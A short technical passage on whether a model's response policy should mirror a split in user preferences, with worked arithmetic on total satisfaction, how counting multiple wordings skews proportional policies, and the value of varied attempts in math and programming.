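Even real disagreement among users does not settle whether a policy should match the split in their preferences. If 60% of users prefer X and 40% prefer Y, a policy that always answers X gives 60% of users their preferred answer. A policy that matches the split does so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Users in the minority get their preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never, but the majority loses more in total. Someone who values total satisfaction should choose X, while someone who thinks every group should be represented may prefer the split.

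The proportions also depend on how one counts responses. If Y can be worded in three equally good ways, a policy proportional to e^r gives each wording its own share, so Y's total rises from 40% to 67% even though no rater's opinion has changed. Matching the raters' opinions would require grouping responses by meaning before setting the proportions.

Variety is also useful in mathematics and programming, where there may be only one right answer but many ways to look for it. A policy that tries different approaches over 16 attempts can solve problems that a more repetitive policy misses, even when raters agree.
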